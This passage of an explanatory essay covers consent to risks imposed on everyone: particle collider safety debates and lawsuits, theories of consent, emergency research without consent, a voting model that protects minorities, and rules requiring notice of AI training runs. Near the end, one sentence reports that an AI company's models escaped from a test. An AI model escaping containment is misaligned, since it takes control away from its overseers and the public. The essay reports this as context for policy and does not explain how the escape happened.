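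The neighbours also have a practical use for this information, even though they cannot consent on behalf of the rest of the world. If a pathogen escapes, the first patient will probably go to a local clinic. In 2004 three researchers infected with tularemia sought treatment in three different places, and none of their doctors recognised the disease.

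## Risks that fall on everyone: particle colliders and theories of consent

A particle collider drives two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study the debris. From 1999 onwards, a few opponents argued in letters, papers and lawsuits that the debris might destroy the Earth. They were almost certainly wrong, but the dispute is a good test of theories about consent because the alleged risk fell on every living person and nobody could avoid it by moving. Such an accident would also leave nobody to respond, whereas if a virus escaped from a laboratory in Boston, doctors elsewhere could still isolate patients and look for a vaccine.

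### The feared accidents

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a reader named Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American*, worried that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that this was not credible. He also mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that colliders might make strangelets. Wilczek thought a strangelet disaster was not plausible, but his reply gave the press another danger to ask about.

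Critics eventually proposed several kinds of disaster:

- A strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary atoms. If it were stable and negatively charged, it might pull in nearby nuclei, convert them and keep growing until the Earth was a dense ball about a hundred metres across.
- A microscopic black hole might sink into the Earth and slowly swallow it. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, by a process called Hawking radiation that nobody has observed.
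- Empty space might not be in its most stable state. A violent enough collision could tip a tiny region into a more stable one, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- A magnetic monopole, a particle with a north pole but no south, might make the protons in ordinary atoms decay.

The main evidence for safety came from cosmic rays, fast particles that have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could destroy planets, astronomers would not see so many intact objects. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border, built by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. KIT, a German technical university, estimates that nature has already produced as many collisions on Earth as about a million experiments like the LHC would.

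The comparison is imperfect because debris from a cosmic ray hitting a stationary nucleus on the Moon keeps moving fast and might fly straight through, while two beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris, which the Earth might capture. For RHIC, three theorists at CERN instead considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down, drift into newly forming stars and eventually make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for that to happen often. For the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used white dwarfs, dead stars so dense that they would stop even a fast black hole. The white dwarfs astronomers have observed are older than they could be if dangerous black holes were consuming them.

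CERN's safety group, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, reviewed all four hazards in 2008 and found no risk. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) points out that CERN's reasons for dismissing black holes had changed over the years. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has hidden extra dimensions. A 2003 CERN report relied on black holes evaporating, which a leading theorist questioned the following year, and the argument from white dwarfs was added in 2008. A conclusion that stays the same while its supporting arguments change may be the product of bias, or it may be true for several independent reasons. CERN had a much better case by 2008 than in 1999.

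### Why the courts would not decide

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC until the US government prepared an environmental impact statement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), dismissed the case that September, just over two weeks after CERN had sent the first beam around the ring. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10 percent of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that this involvement was not a "major Federal action", so the law requiring impact statements did not apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she quoted the Supreme Court's ruling on fear at Three Mile Island, in which the Court directed people with policy objections to the political process.

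In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with the result for different reasons. It found that Wagner's fear was speculative, that an order against the American government would not stop a machine that government did not control, and that the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit. This reasoning is legally sound, but the political process offered Wagner very little. A voter in Hawaii could help elect a Congress that paid for a tenth of the collider, but could not help elect anyone who had a vote on whether to switch it on.

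Legal challenges in Europe also failed. Treaties with Switzerland and France protect CERN from lawsuits in those countries. A German woman tried to make her government use its seat on CERN's council to block the experiments. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's constitutional court, refused to hear her complaint because she had not substantiated it. According to the court's statement in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), she could not coherently explain how the disaster she feared would happen. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for an emergency halt in a short email that gave no reasons. A higher administrative court in Münster later considered the safety reports and found no evidence to doubt them, according to Vice's *CERN Is Not Creating World-Destroying Black Holes, Court Rules*.

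Judges can act on a risk alone. Johnson cites a 1946 American case in which a railway wanted to stop a coal mine from removing the pillars of rock under a mountainside. The trial judge thought a landslide was very unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeals court overruled him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The case shows that a claim does not automatically fail because the harm is unlikely, though the court's rule, taken literally, would also close the railway, since running trains puts lives at some risk.

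Johnson recommends that a judge who cannot follow the physics look at how the experimenters reached their conclusion. CERN's safety report had five authors, who all gave CERN's theory division as their address, though one was based permanently in Moscow. CERN's chief science officer told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that its officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero, rather than very small. John Ellis, one of the five, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion" because in his view the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter. He may well have been right, but a review by someone already certain of the answer adds little to anyone else's confidence. Outside reviewers were scarce because about half the world's particle physicists did their research at CERN.

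### How small is small enough?

The CERN theorists who studied RHIC had calculated that the chance of a strangelet destroying the Earth during its ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. They described this as a "safe and stringent upper bound". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by the world's population:

2/100,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 people = 120 expected deaths

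The figure of 120 deaths from RHIC is an average, and also an upper limit, since the true risk could be zero. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, accepted that the risk was zero according to current theory, but he objected to using the upper limit as reassurance. He argued that no government would have allowed RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people through a radiation leak. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN team, called the multiplication "absurd".

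Brookhaven's own committee said in the first version of its report that figures allowing a chance of catastrophe as high as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee withdrew the phrase and said that its theoretical arguments were enough by themselves. In April 2003, nearly three years after RHIC had started, Brookhaven's website still sent readers to the original version.

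Kent proposed a stricter standard, borrowed from British rules on nuclear waste. Under those rules, operators should keep reducing the risk until the most exposed group, perhaps five people, faces less than one chance in a million of serious harm each year. That allows 0.000005 expected deaths a year. For a catastrophe that would kill six billion people to stay within that limit, its annual probability would have to be below about 1 in 1,000 trillion. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the risk from colliders with the risk from asteroids, which may have about one chance in a billion of wiping out humanity in any year. Kent replied that people would not accept natural mortality as an excuse from a company whose product killed 10,000 people a year.

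The fairest criticism of Kent's standard is that it leaves out benefits. A discovery at RHIC might one day save lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 1 in 1,000 trillion. But Brookhaven had told the public that the risk was negligible, without arguing that the physics justified it. Kent wanted governments, advised by experts with no stake in the decision, to agree on a limit for acceptable risk before anybody proposed a particular experiment.

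Even a tiny calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation. In ordinary research, scientists can ignore an idea with a 1 percent chance of being right. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, warns that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the error could end the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula:

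chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such reports contains a serious flaw, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The chance of disaster from a flawed report is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. The strangelet calculation for RHIC had around thirty steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong.

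Ord and colleagues concluded that CERN's safety report should not settle the question of whether the LHC is safe. The weak point in their own argument is that nobody has a good estimate of the chance of disaster if the report is flawed. Their best example of a flaw also shows that a mistaken argument can have a true conclusion. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since no one would be left to observe it if it had been destroyed. When they corrected for this, they still got a risk below one in a trillion per year. Using several independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did, also makes a safety case more reliable, because all of them would have to fail together.

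### Whose agreement would count?

None of this settles who was entitled to accept the risk, whatever its size. In medicine each subject must agree. If the same rule applied to a collider, everyone on Earth would have a veto, and unanimity is nearly impossible in a large group even when almost everybody is willing. If each of 100,000 people agrees with probability 0.9999, the chance that all of them agree is:

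0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000

If each of six billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would consent would be about 1 in 400. Giving everyone a veto would therefore in effect ban any experiment that puts everyone at risk.

Some philosophers replace actual consent with hypothetical consent, meaning what reasonable people would accept if they did not know how they personally would fare. This works quite well for a reactor, where most people gain a little and a few neighbours bear most of the danger. It is less useful for a collider, because everyone would share the same fate and the answer depends mainly on the probability of disaster, which the two sides disputed. A more basic objection is that people who would have agreed have still not been asked; as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin put it, a hypothetical contract is "no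 contract at all".

Consent through elected government involves actual decisions by officials. CERN's council gave each of its twenty member states one vote, and most decisions needed only a simple majority. Politicians could also get their own advice. *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008) examined the black-hole question for the German parliament's research service, which updated the study five days before the first beam. But the member states contained only about 7 percent of the world's population. While their governments could accept a flood risk on behalf of Europeans, it is much harder to see how they could accept a risk of the world ending on behalf of Nigerians. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes between whether those in power perform well and whether the people subject to them accept their right to decide. The distinction is about AI, but it also applies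 to CERN, which could be entirely correct about black holes and still lack that acceptance.

Compensation is the usual remedy when consent is impractical, and Congress relied on it for reactors in 1957. After a collider disaster that killed everyone, there would be nobody left to pay or be paid. CERN could in theory pay beforehand. If one values a life at $10 million, Kent's 120 expected deaths come to $1.2 billion, or 20 cents for each person on Earth. Few people would feel that 20 cents had settled the matter, partly because CERN would set the amount and nobody could refuse it.

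The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. In his view, others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. In road traffic, for example, people endanger one another, but all of them can use the roads. This condition avoids the universal veto without letting a large benefit to some people excuse any risk to others.

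A farmer in Malawi gets some benefit from particle physics, including the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN in 1989. But physicists usually defend colliders for the knowledge itself, and the farmer runs no experiment that endangers people in Geneva. Colliders pass Hansson's test more easily if the system is science as a whole, which has given her vaccines and better seeds. That system would need common rules so that no laboratory could choose its own risk limit. Kent's proposal to agree on limits in advance would be one such rule.

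### Technology as a social experiment

Hansson's test addresses whether a risk is fair, but it offers less guidance when nobody knows how large the risk is. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger's 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering* describes every engineering project as an experiment on the people it affects. Martin and Schinzinger argued that because engineers never know everything about a bridge or a reactor before people use it, they should monitor the results and seek something like informed consent. When engineers cannot identify each affected person, Martin and Schinzinger would accept agreement from a group that represents people with similar interests and exposure, provided that the relevant information has been widely published.

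In the late 1980s the German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer argued that scientists increasingly use society as their laboratory. Nobody can learn how a nuclear power industry behaves without building one, or how an organism behaves in the environment without releasing it. The public then bears risks that used to stay inside a research institute.

In 2016 the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel turned this idea into sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment, based on principles from medical ethics. They fall into four groups:

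- To avoid harm, experimenters should have no other reasonable way to learn what they need. They should contain the risks, monitor the results, scale up gradually, and be able and willing to stop.
- There should be a reasonable prospect of social benefit, and it should be clear who is responsible for what.
- The people exposed should know about the experiment, be able to influence it, and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it.
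- Hazards and benefits should be fairly shared, with extra protection for vulnerable people. Harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

Van de Poel does not require each person's consent, but the LHC still has trouble meeting his conditions. Nobody can withdraw from an experiment that puts the whole planet at risk, and nobody could reverse the planet's loss or compensate for it. CERN did scale up the collision energy, from 8 trillion electron volts in the first run to 13 trillion in 2015, but mainly because a faulty electrical connection had damaged the machine in 2008. Scaling up gradually protects people only when small experiments can cause only small accidents, and a single dangerous strangelet would be enough to destroy the planet. Kent suggested that preliminary experiments could instead test the assumptions behind the safety case.

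### Emergency medicine without individual consent

The American rule on emergency research, which the FDA adopted in 1996, already allows experiments on people who have not agreed to them, but it requires community consultation and public disclosure. Doctors may enrol a patient who is unconscious or too ill to decide, if the condition is life-threatening and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The study must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit and be impracticable to carry out any other way. If there is time, doctors must try to reach a relative, who can refuse. They must also tell the patient or family about the study as soon as they can, and an independent committee must monitor the results.

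Northfield Laboratories, a company near Chicago, used the rule to test PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin. Between 2004 and 2006 its trial enrolled 714 badly bleeding patients at 29 American trauma centres. Ambulances do not usually carry blood, so crews gave half the patients salt water and the other half PolyHeme. In hospital, the salt water group received donated blood as needed, while the PolyHeme group could stay on the substitute for up to twelve hours.

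Three bioethicists, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, objected to the hospital stage in an open letter in 2006. They argued that the exemption no longer applied once a patient reached the hospital, because real blood was available there and was a satisfactory treatment. Hospitals had held public meetings, and residents who objected could wear a bracelet that told ambulance crews to leave them out. This gave informed residents a real way to refuse, but most people had probably never heard of the study, and few are likely to wear a bracelet in case they are hit by a car.

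After thirty days, 13.4 percent of the PolyHeme patients had died, compared with 9.6 percent of the others. The difference could have been due to chance, but heart attacks were also more common with PolyHeme. The FDA refused to approve it in 2009, and the company closed. The consultation did not prevent what the bioethicists saw as a basic flaw in the design, though they could identify it from the published plan. A collider's neighbours could also be consulted and informed, but they would not have the direct benefit, the bracelet or the chance to leave the study.

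### A vote that protects minorities

Consultation binds nobody, while a universal veto lets one person bind everybody. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, developed a mathematical model of something in between. Each voter ranks a list of options and marks the ones they could accept. The method then works out which options society consents to, which may be all of them, some or none, and leaves the final choice to a later decision. It can rule an option out for three reasons:

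- Too few voters accept it.
- It would come at a disproportionate cost to a minority.
- A clearly better option is available.

The central idea is that a minority's power to block should depend on both its size and how much support the option has. A group can block an option if none of its members accepts it and

members of the group ÷ voters who accept the option > 1 − share of all options that every member prefers to it

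Suppose 100 people vote on ten plans. The objectors agree on their ranking and reject every plan they want to block, while everyone else accepts all ten:

| Objectors | Supporters | Objectors ÷ supporters | Plans they can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.01 | none |
| 20 | 80 | 0.25 | their 2 least favourite |
| 40 | 60 | 0.67 | their 6 least favourite |
| 51 | 49 | 1.04 | all 10 |

The main result is a proof that this pattern holds in general. Among *n* voters, a united group of *s* voters, up to half the total, can block up to a fraction *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options, however everyone else votes. No option passes unless at least half the voters accept it. A further step compares the remaining options in pairs, so that if everybody accepts some option, the less popular ones drop out.

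Dong and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including 319 cases in which people had ranked AI-written answers to ethical questions. In 50 of those cases, simple majority approval let through an answer that a minority should have been able to block, while the new method never did. These tests support the mathematics, but none of them involved people deciding whether to accept a physical danger. The model also assumes that voters report their views honestly. It starts from a list of voters, so it cannot be used to decide whether Key Haven or the whole county should make the decision about mosquitoes.

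When the method is applied to a collider, the result depends heavily on who writes the list of options. If the only choices are to run the machine or leave it off, 34 objectors out of 100 can block running it, since 34 ÷ 66 is just over one half. If the other 66 find leaving it off unacceptable, the method rejects both options, and someone still has to decide what happens. If the laboratory instead lists nine ways to run the collider and one way not to, the 34 objectors could block only their five least favourite plans, and the machine could start under any of the other four.

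## Prior notice of AI training runs, 2023 to 2026

Walter Wagner could try to stop CERN's collider before it started because he knew where it was, what it would do and roughly when. An AI company can finish a training run before anyone outside knows it has begun. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on March 14, 2023. In those seven months, its staff and some outside testers tried to make the model misbehave. For the last five weeks, people trying Microsoft's new Bing were using a version of GPT-4 without knowing it. No American or European law required OpenAI to tell a government about any of this, and officials normally found out about a new model when the company announced it.

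By then the training, most of the testing and months of internal use were over, so officials could respond only to the release. Since 2023, governments have written several rules to get information sooner. In the table, 10²⁵ means a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times that number.

| Rule | Recipient | Information | Timing | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Commerce Department | Training above 10²⁶ operations, security, test results | Before and during training | None |
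| EU AI Act, Article 52 | European Commission | Notice that a model meets or will meet the 10²⁵ threshold | Within two weeks | A list of models, possibly much later |
| California's SB 53, published documents | Everyone | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Framework yearly, report by release | Yes, with redactions |
| California's SB 53, internal use | State emergency office | Summaries of risk assessments | Every three months | None |
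| US voluntary review (2026) | Federal government | Preview of a powerful model | Before release | None |

### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

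For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10²⁶. These models are much smaller than chatbots, and one that could help someone design a virus might need far less training. When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶. The lower threshold mattered sooner because ESM3, a protein model announced in June 2024, used about 10²⁴ operations.

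Companies also had to report the location of any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. The government would therefore know where a reportable run could take place, but people living nearby would not be notified. This requirement is the closest any of these rules has come to the site notice for a reactor.

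In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report each quarter any training above the threshold that they had done or planned to do in the next six months. Officials would keep the reports confidential. The rule could have given the government six months' warning of some runs, but a company that decided in early January on a two-month run might not have reported it until April, after the run had finished.

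President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized its rule. The order gave officials prior notice of training runs, which they could use to ask questions, prepare their own tests or warn other agencies, but it never let them refuse a run. No later federal rule has replaced the order.

### Two weeks in Europe

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the company learns that it will. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

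The EU AI Act can require notice before training begins, because the duty to notify applies once a company learns that a model will meet the compute threshold. Companies reserve chips and assemble data long before a large run, so they know roughly how much compute it will use. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, they should estimate that amount before the main run begins.

A company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission must keep a public list of models that pose systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets, but the Act doesn't require a model to be listed before its release. The Act may also not require notice of models that a company keeps to itself. As Kodama and Chen note, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that had no plans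 to sell a model in Europe could argue that it owed no notice.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for complying with the AI Act also accept outside testing before release. The code recommends giving independent evaluators at least twenty working days with a new model, including a version with minimal safeguards if one exists and security allows. A company can skip outside testing if the new model is similar to an earlier one and at least as safe.

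### When a run passes the threshold

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and a token is a word or piece of a word. To process one token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

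Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, close to the figures Meta published for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

If the run lasts 90 days at a steady rate, it uses 4 × 10²³ operations a day. It passes the European threshold on about day 25. It would need 250 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the company would have had nothing to report under Biden's order.

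The European duty begins when the company knows that the model will pass 10²⁵, and it knows this from its own plan. If it settles its estimate on the first day of training, the notice is due by day 14. If it fixed the plan twelve weeks before training, the notice is due ten weeks before training starts. If the duty began only when the run passed 10²⁵, the company could wait until day 39 to send its notice, when the run was already 43 percent complete. The date on which a company knew is open to dispute, because plans change and runs fail.

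Even a letter on day 14 would be useful, because an official who replied promptly could ask about the security of the model file and the design of the sandbox before post-training and testing began.

### The American states

California came close to requiring disclosure before training. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before starting to train a very large and expensive model, publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 the following year, and presented it in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* as a way to make the largest companies disclose their safety practices. Newsom signed SB 53, and it took effect in January 2026.

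SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and protect their models from theft. According to Kodama and Chen, the framework is legally binding once published, and the penalty for breaking it is up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it.

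Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This is the only part of the law that routinely informs anyone outside the company about a model before its release. The internal use may already have gone on for weeks by the time the office receives the summary, and the law exempts the summary from public records requests.

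The law therefore covers a company as soon as it starts its first run of this size, but the company does not have to disclose that the run has started. If it has little revenue, it does not have to publish a framework either. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train the largest model in the world without having to tell the public anything until release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a more detailed framework than California's law and much faster incident reports, but Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar. Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, groups the three states' requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of those categories covers notice of a particular training run.

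Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, explain the reasoning for this approach. Because the companies have most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later laws without fixing rules that might soon be out of date. This is a sensible reason not to require a licence for each run, but a weaker one for leaving out notice, because the dates and sizes of training runs are also evidence, and a company could supply them in a short letter.

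California may soon ask more of AI developers. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, wanted the state to strengthen it after the company's own models escaped from a test, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November 2026 the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

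### A federal review with unpublished rules

In mid-2026, a presidential order asked companies to voluntarily share previews of powerful new models with the government before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Unlike Biden's order, it covers finished models, so officials would see a model only after the training run and probably after much of the company's own testing.

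The details were supposed to come in a framework due on August 1. A few days before then, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the open questions, which included how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

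*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large developers had read the government's review framework, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published. This resembles the Fermi 1 dispute of 1956, when the company applying for a reactor permit could read the safety committee's letter but the governor of Michigan could not. There may be good reasons to hide the test questions, since someone could train a model to pass them, but it is hard to see why the public should not know which models the government reviews, how long the reviews take, or what happens if a model does badly.

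The plan also exempted lower-cost open models, whose files anyone can download, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). If these models stay well behind the frontier, the exemption spares small developers a pointless delay. But nobody can recall the copies of an open model after its release, so a review can prevent harm only if it happens before then.

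A company's preview is useful to the public only if the reviewers can report problems, and their independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, which is meant to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Strong models below the threshold

Nearly all the mandatory rules depend on compute because developers have to budget for chips and so know how much compute they will use before training, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute as a first filter to identify models that warrant notification and closer scrutiny, then rely on evaluations and risk assessments to decide which precautions are needed.

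In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. This makes the filter look much less reliable. The company later clarified that the total included the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to that post pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more.

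Suppose that a company needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach some dangerous ability, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year:

| Year | Operations needed | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | no | yes |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | no | yes |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | no | no |

The ability is as dangerous in year 3 as in year 0, but by then a model that has it falls below every threshold in the table. A rule set at 10²⁶ stops covering such models after one year. California's law would still cover a company that had previously trained a larger model, but its duty to publish a report at release applies only to models above the threshold. A company that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the law.

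Part of the change comes from where companies spend their compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when European officials drafted the AI Act. Developers now also use one model to write training text for another, or train a small model to imitate a large one. A company could keep a very large model internal and release a small imitation that falls below the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around ever larger pretraining runs would fit poorly once companies improved models by letting them reason for longer. That reasoning happens when somebody uses the model, after the count of training operations has ended.

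A lower threshold would again cover some of these models, but it would also cover many that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise any fixed threshold over time or cope with a large number of models. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objected that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

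Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. This solves the problem of a growing number of covered models, but more of the efficient models would fall below the threshold, because one company's enormous run would raise it for everyone else.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's losses. Researchers can forecast a model's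 loss before training it, so a company could give notice that its next run was likely to pass a limit. Better methods lower the loss even without extra compute, which fixes the fault in the table above. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and Kaplan thought it had drawbacks that any scheme would need to compensate for.

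Despite these problems, compute is still a useful trigger, because an unusually large run is worth asking the company about. But a run below the threshold may also be dangerous. Newsom objected to SB 1047 in 2024 partly on the grounds that smaller models could turn out to be just as dangerous, though a year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold.

### What companies announce on their own

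In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess the risks of their models before releasing them and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also agreed to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They would share details they couldn't publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They did not promise to tell anyone before a training run began.

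On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The run would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and the security of its file. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. News outlets reported the delay the same day, including Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

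This gave the public worldwide at least a month's notice, which no law required. If the run had begun in November as planned, most people would probably have learned of the model only when Anthropic released it. Legislators and reporters could now ask what security work the company was doing and how it would decide that the work was finished. They did not learn the run's size, its location, or what capabilities the company expected the model to have.

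The announcement also weakens the argument that notice would help rivals by revealing a company's schedule. Amodei described American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so the schedule has some commercial value, but Anthropic published it anyway. However, a company will more readily publish a date when doing so shows that it is being careful. Anthropic might not have announced a run it was bringing forward, and a rule would have to cover both cases.

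Anthropic has also begun to publish regular figures about its work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. If the company keeps publishing them, readers could see whether more compute was going into training, or whether AI systems were doing more of the research with less supervision. The figures describe the company as a whole, so they are closer to a factory's annual emissions report than to a letter about a particular experiment.

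### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amodei had already proposed going further by letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees.

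Anthropic announced in October that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic could not veto their reports but could remove any information that was not already public. OpenAI's November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

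These assessors can get information that no regulator currently receives. Someone who attends meetings and reads internal documents would probably hear about a training run while the company was still planning it. They may also notice if staff ignore a written procedure. Boston University's biosafety committee could not detect this from its paperwork when researchers there caught tularemia.

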